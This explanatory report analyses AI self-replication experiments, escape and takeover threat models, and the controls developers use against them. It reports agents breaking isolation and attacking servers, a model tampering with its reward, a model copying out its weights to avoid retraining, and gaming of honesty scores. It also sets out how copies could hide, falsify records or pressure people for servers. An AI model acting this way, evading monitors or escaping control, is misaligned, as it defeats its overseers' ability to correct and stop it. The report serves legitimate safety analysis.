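Palisade's copies needed data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether models could spread through badly secured household devices instead. According to *Claude团队又搞事* ("The Claude team is at it again"), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, the two Anthropic researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and split a model with 26 billion weights across the boxes. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 43 minutes, compared with 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

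Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, once included about 2 million machines, many of them boxes like these. Together they would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 chips, while the example training run in this report used 26,000.

People set up the model on the television boxes. In another test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a separate model with 8 billion weights through an isolated network of eight cloud machines, so this test too involved one model installing another. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) ("Anthropic warns") adds that the researchers deliberately left out the break-in because earlier work had already tested small models on it.

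Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion weights installed a model on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation passed on notes about what had worked, the success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. This is a simple form of Lamarckian inheritance in which the weights never change.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. They expect such models to take days to double in number. That would give defenders a chance. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, internet providers removed 92% of an earlier network of hijacked devices, Mirai, in 14 days by isolating infected connections. At a steady rate, that halves the number of infected devices every:

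14 × ln 2 / −ln 0.08 = 3.8 days

Under the same countermeasures, AI copies would die out unless their number doubled in less than 3.8 days. However, an AI system might adapt to them, which Mirai's fixed code could not do.

### How much harder are defended networks?

Outside experts mostly accept Palisade's results but doubt that they would hold in well-defended networks. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even medium monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads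 from computer to computer by itself.

Air and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each one held login details that real applications rarely expose. The agents were also told which machine to attack. Outside a test, an agent would have to find a server that is reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

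They are less convinced that defenders would notice the copying. Companies that work with AI move large model files all the time, and a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, many of which move little data. O'Reilly thinks defenders would easily notice 100 gigabytes moving through a company network after every break-in. He is probably right about an ordinary office network, but in a data centre that trains or serves models, the same transfer could look like normal work.

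### Obstacles for a frontier model

The most capable models have a harder time copying themselves than the Qwen models in these tests. They first have to get their weights out of the company that runs them, and their files are much larger. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, while the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples is 17 times as large and would take correspondingly longer to transfer.

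Such a model also needs specialised hardware. Just to hold its weights in memory, it would need:

2,000 / 80 = 25 H100 chips

The chips would also need fast connections between them, which scattered hijacked machines don't have. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the number of chips needed to about seven, with some loss of quality. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources required.

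Paying for chips is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Renting 25 chips costs roughly $1,500 to $2,400 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. A model that couldn't pass an identity check might have trouble renting them, but it could use stolen accounts. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes human criminals running up bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' cloud and AI accounts in 2026.

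A frontier model could avoid many of these obstacles by installing a smaller model and giving it instructions, as Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade test. The smaller model would be much easier to run and hide, but it would be less capable and might not share whatever goals the frontier model had.

### Cases outside tests

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Sourbut, who helped to develop RepliBench, distinguishes between several events that news reports often call "rogue AI". Sourbut writes that AI systems have already broken out of restricted environments and into other people's computers, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

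The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example of the first two. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The account doesn't mention any agent copying model weights.

Other incidents involve only parts of self-replication. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, described by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining can bring in money, but it doesn't create a copy of the agent. TechRadar reports that Google found a criminal system that finds security flaws and exploits them automatically with the help of several language models. The report describes attacks on websites but doesn't mention the system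 copying its models onto them.

In November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might have caused computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. IBTimes UK reports that investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

There is also little evidence that models try to replicate without prompting. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts as of its 2025 report. Models sometimes try in more contrived tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

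The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that no large model is spreading widely, because doing so would take many expensive chips, whose owners would probably notice the loss. It is weaker evidence about small models, since one person could run a copied model on a single rented chip without attracting attention.

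## What do these differences mean for human control and for AI takeover?

In a takeover, AI systems, or a few people using them, gain power that the rest of humanity cannot take back. Writers who take this possibility seriously often point to digital advantages such as speed and easy copying. But some of the same properties make an AI system easier to control than a person, because its developer can stop it, read records of what it did and return it to an earlier state.

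### The takeover argument

In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that enough AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if they weren't far more intelligent than people. He imagines that each system can do what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

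Combined with points that Bostrom and others have made, the argument has five premises:

1. Copying gives AI systems numbers, so that one model can become a workforce as large as a country's.
2. Copies share goals, so they can coordinate better than people.
3. AI systems act faster than people can respond.
4. Copies on other computers survive when people shut some of them down.
5. AI systems can modify themselves in ways that undo their safety training, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful acts.

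Even if all five are true, AI systems would take over only if they tried. Karnofsky leaves for later whether they would try, and asks readers to assume that, "for some weird reason", people build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks their ability to do so matters anyway, because very few things could end civilisation even if they tried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would try to take over. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building such AI. An AI system gets its goals from training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the actual goals to differ from what people want, and a superhuman system to use the world's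 resources for those goals. Kraus (2025) treats their case as still open in the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

An argument with several uncertain steps can be weaker than any one of them. In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

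0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The multiplication is valid, but small changes to each number have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the six probabilities by a tenth of its value, capped at 1, would increase the result from 5% to about 9%.

### Would AI systems seek power?

Here, a system seeks power if it repeatedly chooses actions that increase its control over people or resources, whether or not it values power for its own sake. Omohundro's reasoning about self-protection also applies to acquiring money and computing power, because they help with almost any goal.

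Experiments support the weaker claim that training can make a model willing to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other computers and tampered with the program that calculated its reward. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

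A takeover would involve actions like these, but the model took them to get a high score. A takeover would also require goals that last well beyond a single task, perhaps for years, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model had such goals. It suggests that developers can reduce the danger by repairing the tasks they use to train models. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the task sets in use. The company admits that some flawed tasks still get through.

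### Numbers and spare hardware

There is good evidence that AI systems could run in large numbers. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents on one problem, and the hardware used for one large training run could probably support around 100,000 instances. Karnofsky expects far more, and he expects people to create most of them because AI labour will be profitable. The instances could also earn money and rent more hardware.

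All these instances would start out working for people, so their number would be a threat only if they turned against their operators. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well for years while companies put them in charge of more machinery, including robots and weapons. He compares this to a population that holds off on isolated, hopeless attacks on its government and waits until it sees a real chance of winning.

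Limiting the number of AI systems could make an escape more dangerous. If people ran only a few human-level systems, most of the world's chips would be available for other uses, and one escaped system could make many copies of itself with little competition for servers. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from Carl Shulman, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The escaped system would have to get access to those chips without attracting attention, which is much harder for a frontier model than for a small one.

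### Copy clans

Bostrom uses the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal. Human organisations put a lot of effort into contracts, supervision and pay because their members want different things, and a copy clan would need much less of this. Sotala cites a 2010 paper in which Shulman argued that copying, deleting and restoring minds could improve coordination further. For example, a copy that cares only about the group's goal has no reason to resist deletion if another copy can continue the work.

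However, identical weights do not guarantee a shared goal. If two copies both want to cure a disease, they want the same outcome and have good reason to cooperate. If each wants to put money into its own account, their goals have the same wording but conflict, because "its own" refers to a different account for each copy.

Copies can also receive conflicting instructions, for example if one works for a company and another for its competitor. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the copies have goals that refer to the same outcome for every copy and that matter more to each copy than its current task.

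Separate AI instances can cooperate without being told to, at least when they have similar tasks. The best evidence so far comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. But helping one another pass a test is much easier than keeping to a shared plan against humanity for years.

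Karnofsky also considers whether AI systems run by different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He thinks they would not if they had more in common with one another than with people and agreed to work together. Such an agreement would have to extend beyond copies of a single model. Models from different companies have different weights and perhaps different goals, so they would have to negotiate and trust each other. A system might gain more by reporting a rival's plan to its own operators than by joining it. But if most of the world used copies of one model, there might be no independent system to report such a plan.

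### How much time would people have to respond?

People can be too slow to stop a digital attack. OpenAI describes its current monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, a fast link could send the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples more than 20 times:

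3,600 / 160 = 22.5

Automatic defences respond much faster than people. Anthropic now runs a program that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Premise 3 therefore holds only if AI systems can outpace automatic defences as well as people, or can find attacks that those defences don't recognise.

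Defenders can also use AI. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use much more of it because of falling costs, particularly in cybersecurity. It is unclear which side would benefit more. An attacker needs only one unprotected route, but a defender can test its own systems in advance and often sees activity that the attacker can't hide.

Physical steps in a takeover would give people more time. Karnofsky's scenario includes robot factories and advanced weapons, and factories take time to build. The delay would help only if people understood what the factories were for. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could own the buildings on paper, and that the factories could produce robots for ordinary customers with a hidden means of taking control of the robots.

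### Surviving a shutdown

In the replication tests, some models set up working copies on weakly defended machines. For a takeover, the copies would also need somewhere safe to grow, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests that AI systems could get people to rent servers for them through persuasion, payment or blackmail. They could also stay on a company's own servers and falsify records to appear to be doing their normal work.

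Copies that survive a shutdown may have little computing power. Suppose people shut down 100,000 instances in large data centres but miss 100 hidden ones. The hidden instances would have about a thousandth of the original capacity, or less if their hardware is worse. Karnofsky accepts that if the plan became obvious too early, people could greatly reduce the number of AI systems by shutting down a few large server sites. Premise 4 matters most if the hidden copies can stay undetected and later regain access to large amounts of hardware.

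People might also be unwilling to shut everything down. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same model, switching it off could cause deaths and large losses. Karnofsky expects an AI headquarters eventually to become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. That would take time, and people might still underestimate the threat in the meantime.

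### Undoing safety training

A model with access to its own weights and to training tools could train a copy of itself not to refuse, as people already do with open-weight models. Deployed models normally lack this access, but agents that help with AI research may have some of it.

The premise also depends on what safety training does. If training only discourages certain actions and leaves the model's goals unchanged, the model might remove those restrictions as obstacles. If training gives the model goals that include avoiding harm, Omohundro's goal-preservation argument implies that the model would try to keep those goals. Developers can't yet reliably tell which has happened, because both models could behave the same way during tests.

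Self-modification also makes it harder for copies to stay united. A copy that rewrites its weights is no longer identical to the others, and its goals may have changed by accident, so the copies may no longer want the same thing. The group could prevent this by testing each change and giving it to every copy at once, but then one bad change would affect all of them.

### Pausing a model

Operators can stop a model in the middle of a task without damaging it and restart it later. In the summer of 2026, for example, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

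OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

Anthropic at first seemed less willing to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, and had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

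These pauses are good evidence that developers could still stop their systems, but weaker evidence about future systems, because the companies' accounts describe no attempt by the models to resist. Stopping work was also complicated. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but OpenAI had no single switch that stopped only the dangerous work and had to move many tasks to more secure systems one at a time.

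Competition makes it hard for an AI company to pause for long. If the leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, a two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of that lead. Anthropic has therefore called for a legal and verifiable way for all companies to slow down together. A company that pauses alone can reduce the risk from its own models, but its competitors can continue developing theirs.

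### Restoring an earlier version

Training programs regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers can return to it if something goes wrong. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they picked up a bad habit. In February 2026, Anthropic used a checkpoint to undo three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview.

The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to its answers, which raised its honesty score without making the answers more honest. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, corrected the training tasks and resumed training.

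This worked because Anthropic noticed the problem and had a clean version to return to. If a fault appears early and nobody notices it for months, every later checkpoint may contain it. Restoring a model also can't undo what its instances have already done on other people's computers.

### Reading a model's records and activity

A computer can record every input a model receives and every command it issues. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they act, and researchers can examine activity inside the network, whereas nobody can monitor an employee's thoughts this way.

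OpenAI's new monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which review the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the work needs.

Written reasoning is useful to overseers only if it reflects what the model is doing. Training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable could teach it to hide its real reasons. Developers try to avoid such training, but Anthropic found that software errors had introduced it into some of its training runs. Records can also be incomplete, or a system might alter them if it gained control of the computer that stores them. Storing them on a separate machine that the model can't reach would make them harder to alter.

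### Thousands of identical trials

Developers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, with no memory of earlier trials. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. With a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Developers can also repeat a trial with one detail changed. Anthropic is using this method to study why its models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By changing what the models knew about their surroundings, it hopes to learn whether they realised the systems were real. Investigators can ask a person why they did something, but they can't make the person relive the day without knowing a particular fact.

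The 3,000 trials provide little information about situations the tests leave out. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests in which a model can't complete its task without breaking the rules.

Using more AI inspectors may not fix this. If ten human inspectors each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is:

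0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

Ten copies of the same AI inspector would probably make many of the same mistakes. If one copy has a 10% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all ten miss it could be as high as 10%. Copies of the model being tested would be even worse inspectors, because they might share a goal with it. Developers can reduce these risks by using different models, simpler programs and human reviewers.

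Shared flaws can also help overseers. Developers who find a fault in one copy know that every copy with the same weights has it, and they can correct all the copies they control with one update. By contrast, a school that discovers a mistake in its teaching has to correct each former pupil separately.

### Controlling chips and electricity

Large AI systems need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both give governments a way to control these systems. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide.

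Proposals differ in how far this control should extend. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superhuman AI, and suggest that nobody be allowed to have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman think that societies with many digital minds would need to know what happens on any hardware that could run one, including private computers. They suggest AI inspectors that report illegal activity and delete everything else they saw. This could protect privacy better than human inspection if everyone could check how the inspectors worked.

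Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on chips. Suppose a government requires a licence for groups of 26,000 chips, because that is what it takes to train a dangerous model in 100 days. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, five years later the same training would need only:

26,000 / 3⁵ = 107 chips

The government could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more owners, including universities and ordinary companies. Chip controls are therefore better at delaying the first developers of a new ability than at permanently preventing others from getting it.

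### Keeping the weights secure

Pausing, restoring and monitoring all require control of the weights. If someone steals or publishes them, the developer can still switch off its own instances, but anyone else with suitable hardware can run the model without its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model because nobody knows where all the copies are.

A 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the supply chain. It also defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold its weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it.

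Limits on outgoing data are useful because the weights are so large. Suppose a data centre allows each instance to send out only as much data as its written answers need. At 50 tokens per second and about four characters per token, that is about 200 bytes per second. The table shows how long the instances would take to send out two terabytes if they used their whole allowance.

| Instances working together | Time to send the weights |
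|---|---|
| 1 | 317 years |
| 100 | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours |

Such limits would protect an internal model with few instances very well. They are less effective for a popular product, because its answers have to reach millions of users. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would also cut the transfer times to a quarter. Even so, the thief would have to hide a large and unusual transfer for hours or days. A person who walks out with a storage drive avoids the limit, so the data centre also needs physical security.

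Stolen weights would be especially valuable in a world that relied on digital workers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who kills a country's human population destroys its production, while one who hacks or replaces its digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its output. Easy copying could therefore give states and criminals a stronger motive to attack.

### Coups with loyal copies

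People could also use AI to take over. The AI systems wouldn't need to want power themselves, because they would be following orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, go on strike or warn the public. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's consent.

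Large conspiracies are risky for human plotters. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

Large human conspiracies are difficult because the participants vary in conscience and judgement. Exact copies of an AI system lack this variety, so if 1,000 of them were involved in a plot, their chances of exposing it would not be independent. Probably none would expose it if the developer had made the model loyal and tested it thoroughly, but many might if the training had failed.

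Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal still alerted the public and increased the pressure on Nixon, who resigned the following year. An obedient AI system would have dismissed the prosecutor without alerting the public.

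Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a leader could gain such a workforce. In one, an institution could openly make its systems loyal to its leader. For example, an army might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when they conflict. In a crisis, pressure to deploy the robots quickly could prevent anyone from correcting this omission.

A leader could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its AI researchers train the next generation of models to serve him, and those models could train their successors the same way. Systems sold to the army or government could then inherit the loyalty without the buyers' agreement. Researchers have already built models with hidden behaviour, but Davidson and colleagues consider today's examples basic and easy to detect. A dangerous loyalty would have to work in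 many unexpected situations, while most known backdoors respond only to particular inputs.

The third way is exclusive access. If one company's models became much better at AI research than its rivals', a few executives or officials could control abilities that nobody else had. They could use those abilities to plan a coup, develop weapons or hide a secret loyalty from outside inspectors.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and protect them from misuse even by senior executives. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to seize power. Independent suppliers would restore some of the variety that copying removes, so a plotter would have to corrupt several different models.

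Some of these measures conflict with protection against AI systems that seek power themselves. Sharing the most capable systems among several groups would give each group's leaders less power than a single, closely guarded project would, but it would make theft more likely because the weights would be stored in more places. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Developers could ease the conflict by giving outside groups access to a model without giving them its weights.

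A coup could also lead to a takeover by AI. If the leader's systems only appeared loyal, the coup might succeed and the systems might then seize power for themselves. By then, the leader would have replaced the people who could have stopped them.

### AI as normal technology

All these scenarios assume that people will give AI systems important roles, or that AI systems can take them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will happen slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Genewein and colleagues take rapid progress seriously but accept that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

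Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Better models speed up invention much more than adoption. In one of their examples, factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have reason to be careful because an independent study found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. An AI system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone gave it control of something critical, so people would have many chances to discover that it was unreliable or harmful.

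Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if it has no access to money, machinery or other computers. Engineers already know many ways to limit access, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs and adding automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should focus on making society resilient, because attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

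Some organisations adopt AI quickly, however, and the caution of hospitals can't protect society from the risks those organisations accept. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI restricted it briefly and released a new version the next day. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

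AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products, and already use AI agents to write most of their code and do part of their research. If compromised systems helped build their successors and the software that monitors them, a takeover could begin inside an AI company before the rest of the economy had adopted those systems. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit what the systems could do at first, but people outside the company might not know there was a problem.

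Extending trust gradually also works badly against deception, because a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every test on the way to a more important role. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better testing and monitoring can solve. That may be right for current models, which often leave plenty of evidence when they misbehave. It is less certain for systems that can recognise a test and predict what their overseers will look for.

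The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the incidents were mostly the ordinary engineering controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as stronger isolation, fewer permissions and automatic cut-offs. But Anthropic admitted that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It added more layers only after its models had entered real computer systems.
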